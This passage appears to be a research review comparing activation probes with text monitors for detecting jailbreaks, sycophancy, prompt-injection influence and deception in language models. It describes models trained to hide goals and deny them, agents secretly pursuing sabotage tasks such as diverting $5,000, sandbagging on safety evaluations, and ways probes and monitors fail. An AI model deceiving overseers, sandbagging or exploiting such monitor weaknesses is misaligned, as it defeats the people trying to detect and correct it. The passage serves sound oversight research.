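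Huang and colleagues checked calibration only on harmful requests that used none of the six jailbreak attacks they studied. For each attack, they report that at most 1% of attempts got past a fixed threshold after ten tokens, compared with 24% to 62% without a defense. This shows that ProbGuard can block these attacks, but not that its probabilities for them are calibrated.

### Probes in production

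Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect attack prompts, and Anthropic has tested probes on live Claude traffic to detect harmful content as the model writes its answer. Neither company designed its probes to predict whether an attack will succeed.

Anthropic's training method discourages early forecasts. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. After that paragraph, a forecaster should give an intermediate probability that dangerous instructions will follow. But Anthropic's probe learns to score the text as harmless until the dangerous part appears, because a single confident false alarm would cut off a harmless answer.

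Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned text classifiers, the larger of them based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They set each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 attempts by human red-teamers to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe let a harmful answer through in about 1.4% of attempts, which was better than the smaller text classifier and almost as good as the larger one. A weighted average of the scores from the probe and the larger classifier did substantially better than either alone, and better than an average of the two text classifiers' scores.

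This is good evidence that a probe can improve on a strong text monitor, but the text may also contain the extra information. The probe reuses the computations of Sonnet 4, presumably a more capable model than Haiku 4.5, so a text classifier built from Sonnet might catch the same attacks. The researchers also chose the weights using the test data, although equal weights did almost as well.

In Anthropic's final system, a probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a Haiku classifier, whose score the system averages with the probe's. Red-teamers attacked this system and three earlier ones:

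| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system has the fewest discovered vulnerabilities per attempt, but one discovery is too few to show that it is safer. The 95% interval for its rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rates of the other three systems. The final system refused 0.05% of real queries, slightly more than the 0.036% for the system with two text classifiers. Its eightfold reduction in compute compared with that system is much clearer than any improvement in safety.

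Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their classifier comparison to 20,000 tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested much longer inputs, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. They trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini models that were prompted but not fine-tuned. The table gives error rates in percent. The overall error covers nine kinds of test data and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

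| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 0.2 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4 | 0.2 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 0.0 | 82.1 | 38.14 |
| Probe using the highest ten-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |

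The linear probe averages its scores over the whole input, so a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely changes the result. Using the highest token scores instead catches every long attack, but it can also flag long harmless inputs, which often contain a few tokens that score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues settled on a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training another kind of probe directly on long inputs worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

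The paper says in places that its best probes outperform the language models, but its main results put Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro slightly ahead of every probe. The error bars are wide enough that this order could be due to chance. The selected probe missed fewer prompts made with existing jailbreak methods than Flash did (2.4% compared with 8.7%), but more of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories (42% compared with 21%).

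### Accuracy or price

For production use, the evidence that probes use less compute than text classifiers is much stronger than the evidence that they are more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues also put the compute for their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a Gemini classifier's.

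A forecast that takes less compute can be valuable even if its incremental skill is zero. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million daily conversations contain a successful jailbreak. A text classifier catches 90% of them, but the company has enough compute to run it on only 100,000 conversations. If it picks those at random, it will catch about 90 jailbreaks. Suppose instead that a probe ranks all million conversations, and the 100,000 it ranks as most likely to contain a jailbreak include 800 of the 1,000. The text classifier will then catch about 720, provided it still catches 90% of the jailbreaks in this group.

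Kramár and colleagues found a similar benefit. A probe that sent its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a combination of the two can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, presumably by sending Flash fewer cases. The error bars are wide here too, so the saving is again more certain than the gain in accuracy.

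Low cost matters much less when there are few cases to check. An outside auditor with 500 transcripts can afford to run the best available text monitor on all of them. The auditor would need evidence that activations improve the forecast to justify asking for access to them.

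## Predicting sycophancy and other undue influence

A reader can usually tell from an answer whether a jailbreak worked. Sycophancy is harder to recognize, because a model that agrees with a user might have given the same answer to anyone. Researchers can test for sycophancy by running the model twice, once with the user's opinion in the prompt and once without it.

### Labels from paired runs

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, so agreement alone isn't enough. Suppose a user describes an argument with a neighbor, adds "I think I was in the right", and asks for a verdict, and the model sides with the user. A researcher then deletes the added sentence and asks again. The original answer counts as sycophantic if the model now sides with the neighbor, but not if it still sides with the user.

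The same label works for any hint, including an answer key left in a file or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and sorted nearly all the answers into three groups:

- **Motivated:** the model switches to the hinted answer.
- **Resistant:** the model keeps its own, different answer.
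- **Aligned:** the model gives the hinted answer with or without the hint.

Once the model has answered, its answer shows which cases are resistant, so a detector only has to separate motivated cases from aligned ones. A forecaster makes its prediction before the model answers, so it has to separate motivated cases from both aligned and resistant ones.

Whether the hint is correct affects which shortcuts a monitor can use. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) used only correct hints in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*. On math problems, a random wrong hint would have matched the unaided answers of the models they checked less than 1% of the time. Almost every answer that matched the hint would therefore have been a positive case, and a monitor could have found these cases by comparing the answer with the hint. Correct hints avoid this problem, but a positive case then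 means that the model would have failed without the hint, so a monitor can do well just by recognizing hard questions.

Labels from paired runs are also noisy. If a model picks the hinted answer half the time whether or not it sees the hint, two independent runs will produce a false positive 25% of the time. Several of these experiments avoid this randomness by taking the model's most likely answer, but that answer can still depend on small details of wording.

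Another common design uses one conversation, in which the user objects to the model's first answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) did this with factual questions in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. After mild doubt from the user, Gemma-3-4B went from right to wrong on 21% of the questions and from wrong to right on 11%. The label therefore needs to account for which answer was correct, or it would count welcome corrections as sycophancy. The transcript contains both answers, so a careful reader can see the change. Activations could add more information with paired runs, because the transcript there never shows what the model would have said without the hint.

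### When the reply shows the change

Genadi and colleagues' best probe identified changes from right to wrong answers with 99.6% accuracy on Gemma-3-4B. They give no text baseline for this figure, and a text classifier might come close, since their example of a sycophantic reply begins "You are absolutely correct to question me!"

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, did test a text baseline. They also asked whether a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy detects another. In their factual conversations, a user makes a false claim, such as that the Nile flows into Lake Victoria, and rejects the assistant's correction. In the opinion conversations, a user states a strong view, the assistant takes a neutral position, and the user objects. GPT-5 labeled whether the model then gave in, and agreed with a human on 88% of a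 sample of 100. The probes read activations from the end of the finished reply. The baseline was a linear classifier on the reply's word counts. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on factual cases | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on factual cases | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinion cases | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
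| Probe trained on opinion cases | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Word counts | Factual | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Word counts | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.84 |

On Gemma, word counts did almost as well as the probe, and on Llama the probe led by 0.03 to 0.08. A language model that read the whole conversation would probably have been a stronger baseline than word counts. The word-count baseline had one advantage, because the researchers had cut each reply down to the part that best showed whether the model gave in.

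Transfer worked well on Gemma and badly on Llama. The average difference in activations between sycophantic and other replies pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of sycophancy on Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84), but not on Llama (−0.11). Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds similarly and that Llama does not. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the word-count classifier transfers. If Llama uses different words when it gives in on opinions than when it gives in on facts, a probe that relied on wording would also transfer badly.

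In either case, a company that trained a Llama probe on factual errors would learn little from it about flattery on matters of opinion. Training on both kinds gave an AUROC of 0.92 on each, but this requires knowing in advance which kinds will matter.

A text baseline can also be unfairly weak. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used system prompts to give a model different personalities, such as one that agrees to keep the peace and one that flatters for approval. Probes identified the personality every time, while a language model that read only the responses was right 57.8% of the time. But that language model never saw the system prompt, which revealed the personality. The probes still reached 96.7% when the researchers replaced these prompts with situations that created pressure to behave in these ways, though a text baseline could read the descriptions of those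 situations too.

Activation-based forecasts made early in a reply have not been tested against forecasts based on the conversation's text. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) used activations from the first 5% to 10% of a reply to predict whether the model would give in to repeated pushback. The method beat other ways of reading activations, but the main results don't include a text forecaster. A reader of the same conversation could see, for example, whether the model had already given in to an earlier objection.

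### Sentences that commit the model

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tried to find the point in a model's written reasoning at which it commits to agreeing with the user. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates, and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favors the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it mentions the tsunami and leans toward the user's suggestion. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral runs, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion meant abandoning an answer it could usually produce.

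Duszenko measured a sentence's effect by generating 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it. If 14 of the first set end in the correct answer and 3 of the second do, the sentence lowered the model's accuracy by 55 percentage points. A sentence that lowers accuracy by at least a chosen threshold is a "sycophantic anchor", and one that raises it by at least that much is a correct-reasoning anchor.

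Linear probes on the activations at the end of each sentence competed with a classifier based on word counts. At a threshold of 20 points, their balanced accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9 | 76.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2 | 72.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2 | 75.9 |

The probe did clearly better on one model, slightly better on another, equally well on the third and 8.7 points worse on the fourth. At a stricter threshold of 50 points, it also did 5.1 points better on Qwen-7B. Label noise may help explain why the probe does better at the stricter threshold. Where the model is right half the time, a sentence with no effect will change the measured accuracy by chance by 20 points or more in about 27% of cases, but by 50 points or more in only about 0.2%.

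The large lead on Llama is weaker evidence than it looks. Activations at the end of a sentence reflect the whole conversation up to that point, while the word counts presumably cover only the sentence. Duszenko also seems to have split the data by sentence rather than by conversation. The Llama data contain 1,462 sycophantic anchors at the 50-point threshold but only 101 sycophantic responses, so labels could easily have leaked from the training set to the test set.

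Duszenko suggests that the probe lost on Falcon because part of that model stores information outside the activations the probe reads. This could be right, but nobody has tested it. Duszenko also reports that probes on Falcon's layer 34 scored exactly 50%, although the paper's main Falcon results come from that layer, so a fault in training is another possibility.

The paper argues that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt. On Llama, a probe was 55% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73% accurate at the anchor. On Qwen-1.5B, however, accuracy was already 68% before the reasoning began and rose only to 77%. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, which also ran before any reasoning, predicted motivated answers with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82. The prompt therefore seems to largely determine the outcome in some cases but not in others.

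### Original and rebuilt activations

If activations do help, it may be because they record what happened when the model gave its answer. Alternatively, a copy of the model might work out just as much by reading the transcript afterwards. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*

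The researchers used anecdotes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each prompt included a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think", and the model had to reply with a single letter, without written reasoning. The test included only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, which was true in 19% to 30% of the test cases, depending on the model.

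Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the conversation had ended. It could use everything the model had computed during the conversation but couldn't change any of it. The researchers trained these weights to answer "yes" or "no" correctly when asked, "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" They had checked that such monitors can use information found only in activations. In that test, a monitor could learn to tell whether they had added or subtracted a random vector inside the model, although the text contained no clue.

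For comparison, they trained monitors on activations rebuilt in three ways:

- **Paraphrase:** another model rewords the anecdote, and the target model reads the new version.
- **New format:** the model reads the exact original text, wrapped into a single user message.
- **Replay:** the model reads the original conversation again, after a system prompt saying that it is a replay.

Every monitor had to predict the same thing, which was how the model had behaved in the original run. The AUROCs were:

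| Forecast based on | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer probabilities alone | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| New format | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations were best on every model, but they never beat the strongest control by more than 0.014. On Gemma-4-12B the lead was 0.004, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The intervals come from five reshuffles of the same data, so they are probably too narrow.

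The new-format monitor is the most informative comparison. It uses the model's weights, but its only input is the transcript, so it is in effect a text monitor built from the model itself. Anyone with the transcript and a copy of the model could build one without recordings from the original run. The experiment has no trained text monitor built from a different model, so it doesn't show what someone without the weights could achieve. Oldfield and colleagues cite recent experiments by Karvonen and others in which activations gave no gain over text.

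The paraphrase monitor did worst of the three controls, but this may have been because it lacked the anecdote's exact wording rather than the original activations. For 13% to 17% of the test cases, rewording the anecdote changed whether the hint made a difference, so the exact wording carried information about the label.

Asking the model directly did much worse than any trained monitor, so the monitors aren't just recovering what the model reports when asked. The answer probabilities did remarkably well for a single number with no training. To see why, let x be the log-odds of the hinted answer without the hint, and suppose the hint adds b. The model gives the hinted answer when x + b is above zero, and the hint changed the answer if x is below zero. If every hint added exactly 3, the total would be between 0 and 3 when the hint changed the answer and above 3 when the model would have given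 that answer anyway, so the answer probabilities would separate the two perfectly. If b varies from 2 to 4, a total of 3 could come from any x between −1 and 1, so the answer probabilities can't show whether the hint changed the answer.

Cases with x near zero are also the most likely to change label when someone rewords the prompt. Oldfield and colleagues looked separately at the cases where a paraphrase had changed the label. Every forecast was worse on these, and on one model the AUROC of the answer probabilities was 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The original activations still did best on all four models, often by a much larger margin than in the full test. Each test set had only about 130 to 170 such cases, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

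A second task tested prompt injection. An agent fetched a proposed code change and had to accept or reject it. The tool's output included a planted note saying that a human reviewer had already approved the change. For Qwen3-14B, the answer probabilities were almost useless on this task, with an AUROC of 0.56, while the original activations scored 0.94 and the replay 0.93. For Gemma-4-12B, the answer probabilities scored 0.82 and the original activations 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. The best simple baseline for one kind of influence can therefore fail on another, so researchers need to choose a baseline for each. The larger models each accepted or rejected nearly every change, which left too few cases of the other kind to test.

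All these monitors worked after the model had seen the hint and answered. In another experiment on Qwen3-14B, the monitor received a conversation without a hint, then the hint itself, and had to predict whether including the hint would have changed the answer. Original activations again gave better predictions than rebuilt ones. So some of the useful information is about how easily the model can be swayed, and is available even when no hint has swayed it.

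These gains are in AUROC, so the incremental skill is unknown. In this experiment, anyone who knows which sentence is the hint can also do better than any monitor by deleting it and running the model again, which gives the label directly. A monitor is more useful when the influence is hard to isolate, as when an agent has read 50 web pages and any of them might contain a planted instruction.

### What the reasoning leaves undecided

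Oldfield and colleagues turned off written reasoning. When a model does reason in writing, the text may show that a hint influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models often acknowledge a misleading hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. A monitor that reads only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin focused on answers whose reasoning didn't mention the hint. Their probes at the end of the reasoning separated motivated from aligned answers better than GPT-5-nano, which read the full reasoning. Probes run before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from thousands of labeled questions, while GPT-5-nano is a small model that had only instructions.

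A stronger reader could also have guessed most of the labels on questions the model usually gets right, just by solving them. The researchers hinted at every option for each question in turn, so on these questions the model will be labelled aligned when the hint is correct and motivated when it follows a wrong one. A probe that registers only whether the model's answer is right would also score well.

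Ferreira and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers trained on the same labels. They fine-tuned versions of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to rely on hints, some of which wrote out their reasoning and some of which gave only an answer. On new questions from the datasets used for training, the AUROCs were:

| Task | Visible output | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.91 |
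| Math | Answer only | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Common sense | Reasoning and answer | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Common sense | Answer only | 0.71 | 0.94 |

When the model wrote out its math, the probe added nothing to the score, because the text usually showed the hint's influence. The answer contradicted the last step of the calculation in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 4% of the other cases. If a model calculates 60 but answers 1,020, the 1,020 probably came from somewhere other than the calculation.

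Common-sense questions make it easier to justify any answer plausibly. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 7% of the others. To test whether such mismatches between reasoning and answer explain the text classifier's success, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the hint-driven cases with reasoning from other questions chosen at random. The classifier's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82, about the same as the probe's AUROC on the unaltered data.

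This is the best evidence on where activations help with undue influence, because the label and the training data stay the same while the amount of evidence in the text varies. Its main weakness is that the researchers trained the models to follow hints, and a probe may detect a habit acquired that way more easily than one that arose on its own. The probe's advantage can also disappear on unfamiliar questions. For a version of the model that reasoned in vectors instead of words, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on a second set of common-sense questions, below the text classifier's 0.62.

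Activations should therefore improve prediction most when the reasoning neither mentions a hint nor conflicts with the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* gives a rough upper limit on how often this happens. Neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of the cases where it had influenced the model, but in some of those a reader could still notice that the answer didn't follow from the reasoning. The limit applies to open models that write out their reasoning, and it would be higher for models that write out less of it.

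## Detecting deception

A researcher who suspects that a hint swayed a model can delete the hint and run the model again. Lies have no such simple check, because the transcript may not show what the model believes. Activations might therefore help more with detecting deception than with detecting other misbehavior.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with two datasets. In one, the model processed simple factual statements after an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The other contained answers to role-playing scenarios. The researchers then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as an AI trader that hides its use of inside information and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on ordinary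 chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still called this performance "insufficient as a robust defence". One problem is that false alarms are easy to avoid in ordinary chat. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), their work is also evidence that probes can react to scenarios about deception even when the model deceives no one. Such a probe would rarely flag a recipe, but it might flag an honest trader who reports an illegal tip.

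Detection rates also depended on how the threshold was set. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. With a threshold set on those averages, the share of deceptive answers caught in the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. They note that the original researchers had also seen detection rates change a lot with small choices, such as which layer to read.

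Even perfect detection in tests like these wouldn't show that activations provide information the text doesn't. In the trading case, the transcript contains the tip, the trade and the false account of it. *AgentDecept* (2026) has a similar example, in which a user asks for a playlist of every recommended song and a supposed compliance notice bans some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaves those songs out and reports that it has finished, without mentioning the omission. A careful reader can catch both lies, so a probe could add little to reading the transcript.

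### New styles and new kinds of lie

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs were at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style of the text changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that on the largest model, a change of style alone reduced the probes to chance. Probes trained on varied styles recovered an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. The activations therefore still contained the information, but the original probes had learned to detect it in only one style.

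Probes can also do worse than random guessing. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, a forum post, describes probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging. On all five models the AUROC was below 0.3, so the probes mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. Reversing the scores would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but one would need labeled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them.

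A reversal like this can happen when a probe relies on a feature that merely correlates with lying in its training data. For example, a probe trained on elaborate lies and short honest answers might learn to measure elaborateness. If it is then tested on short sandbagged answers and elaborate honest ones, it will score the honest answers as more deceptive. *The Geometry of Lies* lists style, negation and the probability of the text among the cues that earlier probes had picked up.

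Better training data might fix this, but the evidence is mixed. *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All* attributes 70% of a detector's performance to the instructions researchers give the model when collecting the training data. Matching those instructions to particular kinds of deception improved accuracy by an average of 20% across ten scenarios. When Cooney and colleagues tried these more varied datasets on 31 models, median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) fell from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen3.5-27B.

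### Models trained to hide a goal

Most of these tests used models that had instructions to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior, such as inventing citations or doing badly at math only in English, and to deny it when asked. They compared four detectors on these denials and on about 5,000 trivia answers from models that had instructions to lie or to be honest. Three of the detectors used activations or answer probabilities:

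| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden behaviors | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, hidden behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on factual statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answer probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROCs show that the probes still ranked the denials better than chance. The thresholds, which gave a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary instructions, were part of the problem. A probe that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks them.

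To find the cause of the drop, Cooney and colleagues put the same secret about the user's gender in the system prompt of a model that hadn't been trained on it. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.85, so training the secret into the model probably caused the drop. The probe trained on factual statements still scored about 0.50, so it seems unsuited to this kind of lie whether the secret comes from training or a prompt.

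The fourth detector was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the answer and any written reasoning but not the system prompt. It scored 0.82 on the hidden behaviors, where it had an advantage because the labels depended on the same written reasoning. The factual-statement probe had the advantage on instructed lies by models that don't write out their reasoning. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored 0.84 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.53. GPT-5.5 Pro could detect that an answer was wrong but had no access to the instruction that made it a lie. That instruction had already affected the activations that the probe read.

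### A larger dataset and larger probes

In March 2026, FAR.AI's deception team argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that white-box methods were more promising than black-box ones. The team also wrote that nobody knew how well probes generalize, and that finding out would take much larger and more diverse datasets. Hollinsworth and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, used FIBS, their dataset of 163,016 transcripts labeled for knowing falsehoods, to test how well probes generalize.

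About three quarters of FIBS consists of existing conversations with a question added. After an honest or dishonest answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. "Yes" is a lie in some transcripts and the truth in others, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing the word. The rest of FIBS includes lies that models told in deception games or under pressure, and false reports of what a tool returned. The researchers controlled for length. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning.

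They trained four kinds of probe, all of which read six layers of the model. The last column gives the number of trained weights for the agent Qwen3.5-397B.

| Probe | What it reads | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token near the end, with the layers' scores averaged | 25,000 |
| Small neural network | The same token, with the layers' scores averaged | 6.3 million |
| Covariance | Every token of the last exchange, including how activations vary together | 3.2 million |
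| Axial | Every token of the last exchange, using a small transformer that compares tokens and then layers | 7.3 million |

To judge an agent's latest action, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the reply, first with "No" and then with "Yes." The probe scores the activations for each reply. The difference between the scores measures how suspicious the action is, so anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

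On FIBS transcripts held out of training, the covariance and axial probes had AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.998, compared with 0.925 for the linear probe. The probes' ranking was less consistent on agent tasks. With Kimi K3 as the agent, the covariance and axial probes reached 0.98 and the linear probe 0.89, but on other large models all four probes were within 0.05 of each other. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family.

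Increasing the training data beyond 39,000 transcripts improved the probes only slightly. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained all four probes on 39,000 transcripts and on about 153,000, for each of three agents. AUROC rose with the larger dataset in all 12 comparisons, and the 95% interval excluded zero in nine of them, but the gain was 0.01 or less in ten. The number of sources made little difference once the dataset was large. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

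### Probes and text monitors on agent tasks

The agent tests used two existing benchmarks, SHADE-Arena, with 14 scenarios and 700 runs per agent, and BashArena, with 628 computer administration and programming jobs and about 3,140 runs per agent. In both, an agent does a job for a user and, in some runs, also has instructions to complete a hidden second task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to repay friends for a shared trip, and the hidden task is to send $5,000 to someone else. The first step toward the hidden task and every later step in the run count as positive cases, and all other steps count as negative. The probe reads each action before its result comes back, so the tests measure detection with little or no lead time.

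On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These differences are small. The published intervals for each detector come from resampling the runs, and SHADE-Arena has only 14 scenarios, so we can't use those intervals to judge whether the probe would still outperform the text monitor in new scenarios.

The differences are much larger at a strict threshold. The table shows the share of positive steps caught on BashArena at a 1% false-alarm rate. The two detectors in each pair were judged on the same steps.

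| Agent | Covariance probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | AUROC, probe | AUROC, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | 0.972 | 0.967 |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 0.991 | 0.967 |

For a company that can review few alarms, catching 73% of these steps instead of 35% matters far more than the 0.004 gain in AUROC. But the text monitors gave scores from 0 to 100, and some gave the top score often, which makes a strict threshold hard to set. GPT-6.1 Sol could not reach a 1% false positive rate on BashArena because between 4.6% and 11.9% of the negative steps either scored 100 or were blocked by its provider's filter. Averaging several scores for each step might have given a finer ranking.

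The probe's lead also disappears in some of the SHADE-Arena results. With Kimi K3 as the agent, Sol caught 65.1% of positive steps at the 1% setting and the best probe caught 64.5%. With Nemotron-3 Ultra and 5% false alarms, Haiku caught 88.9% and the best probe 78.9%. The best probe design also varied by agent, and a company would have to choose one without seeing these results. The covariance probe did best at the 1% setting for Qwen and Kimi, but for Nemotron it caught 29.1% and the linear probe caught 45.6%.

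Refusals make the strongest text monitors hard to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of Qwen's positive steps on SHADE-Arena and about 5% of the negative ones, mostly because of its provider's filter for cybersecurity content. Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded monitors served through commercial interfaces from their main comparison, and in an appendix they treated each refusal as the highest possible suspicion. Under that scoring, Opus can't reach a false-alarm rate as low as 1%, because its refusals on negative steps already exceed that. This is an obstacle for customers who have to use the filtered service, but it is weak evidence of how well Opus could detect hidden tasks if its developer ran it without the filter.

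The probes also had information that the text monitors lacked. When the probes were applied, every agent's context included the system prompt that assigned the hidden task, and Kimi's also included its earlier reasoning. No text monitor saw the system prompt or any agent's reasoning. Knowing that the task is to send $5,000 to a certain account makes the relevant step much easier to spot. Detecting only that a run has a hidden task isn't enough for a high score, because the steps before the agent acts on it are negative cases. On Qwen's SHADE-Arena runs, a detector that did only this would have an AUROC of 0.83. The obvious baseline is a text monitor that also sees the system prompt.

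For Qwen and Nemotron, adding the question removes the earlier reasoning from the context, so the activations come from the model rereading the remaining text. The probe is then in effect a text monitor built from the agent's own weights, like the rebuilt-activation monitors that Oldfield and colleagues tested for sycophancy. It takes far less compute than having a second large model write an assessment of each step, which may be reason enough to use it. But the probe outperforming Haiku isn't evidence that the activations from the original run contained information missing from the full text.

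False alarms also add up over the steps of a run, as Gao pointed out. Qwen's honest BashArena runs averaged 78 steps, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate per step would flag about 54% of them at least once if false alarms were independent across steps.

### The same denial, true and false

An agent's actions leave evidence in the transcript. To test deception that leaves no such evidence, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues. The eighth recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to people who ask about renting computer chips.

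In the key test, two of these models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the axial probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials.

A reader who sees only the denial can't match this, because if both models use the same words, any method that scores only the text gives both denials the same score and has an AUROC of 0.5. The information that makes one denial a lie is in the model's weights, and activations depend on those weights as well as on the text.

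The limit on reading a single denial doesn't apply to all black-box methods. An investigator who can ask other questions has a much better chance of detecting the deception. The Bird Labs model recommended the company in 158 of 159 answers to new questions about chips. The investigator would have to think of asking about chips, though, which is harder when the goal could be anything.

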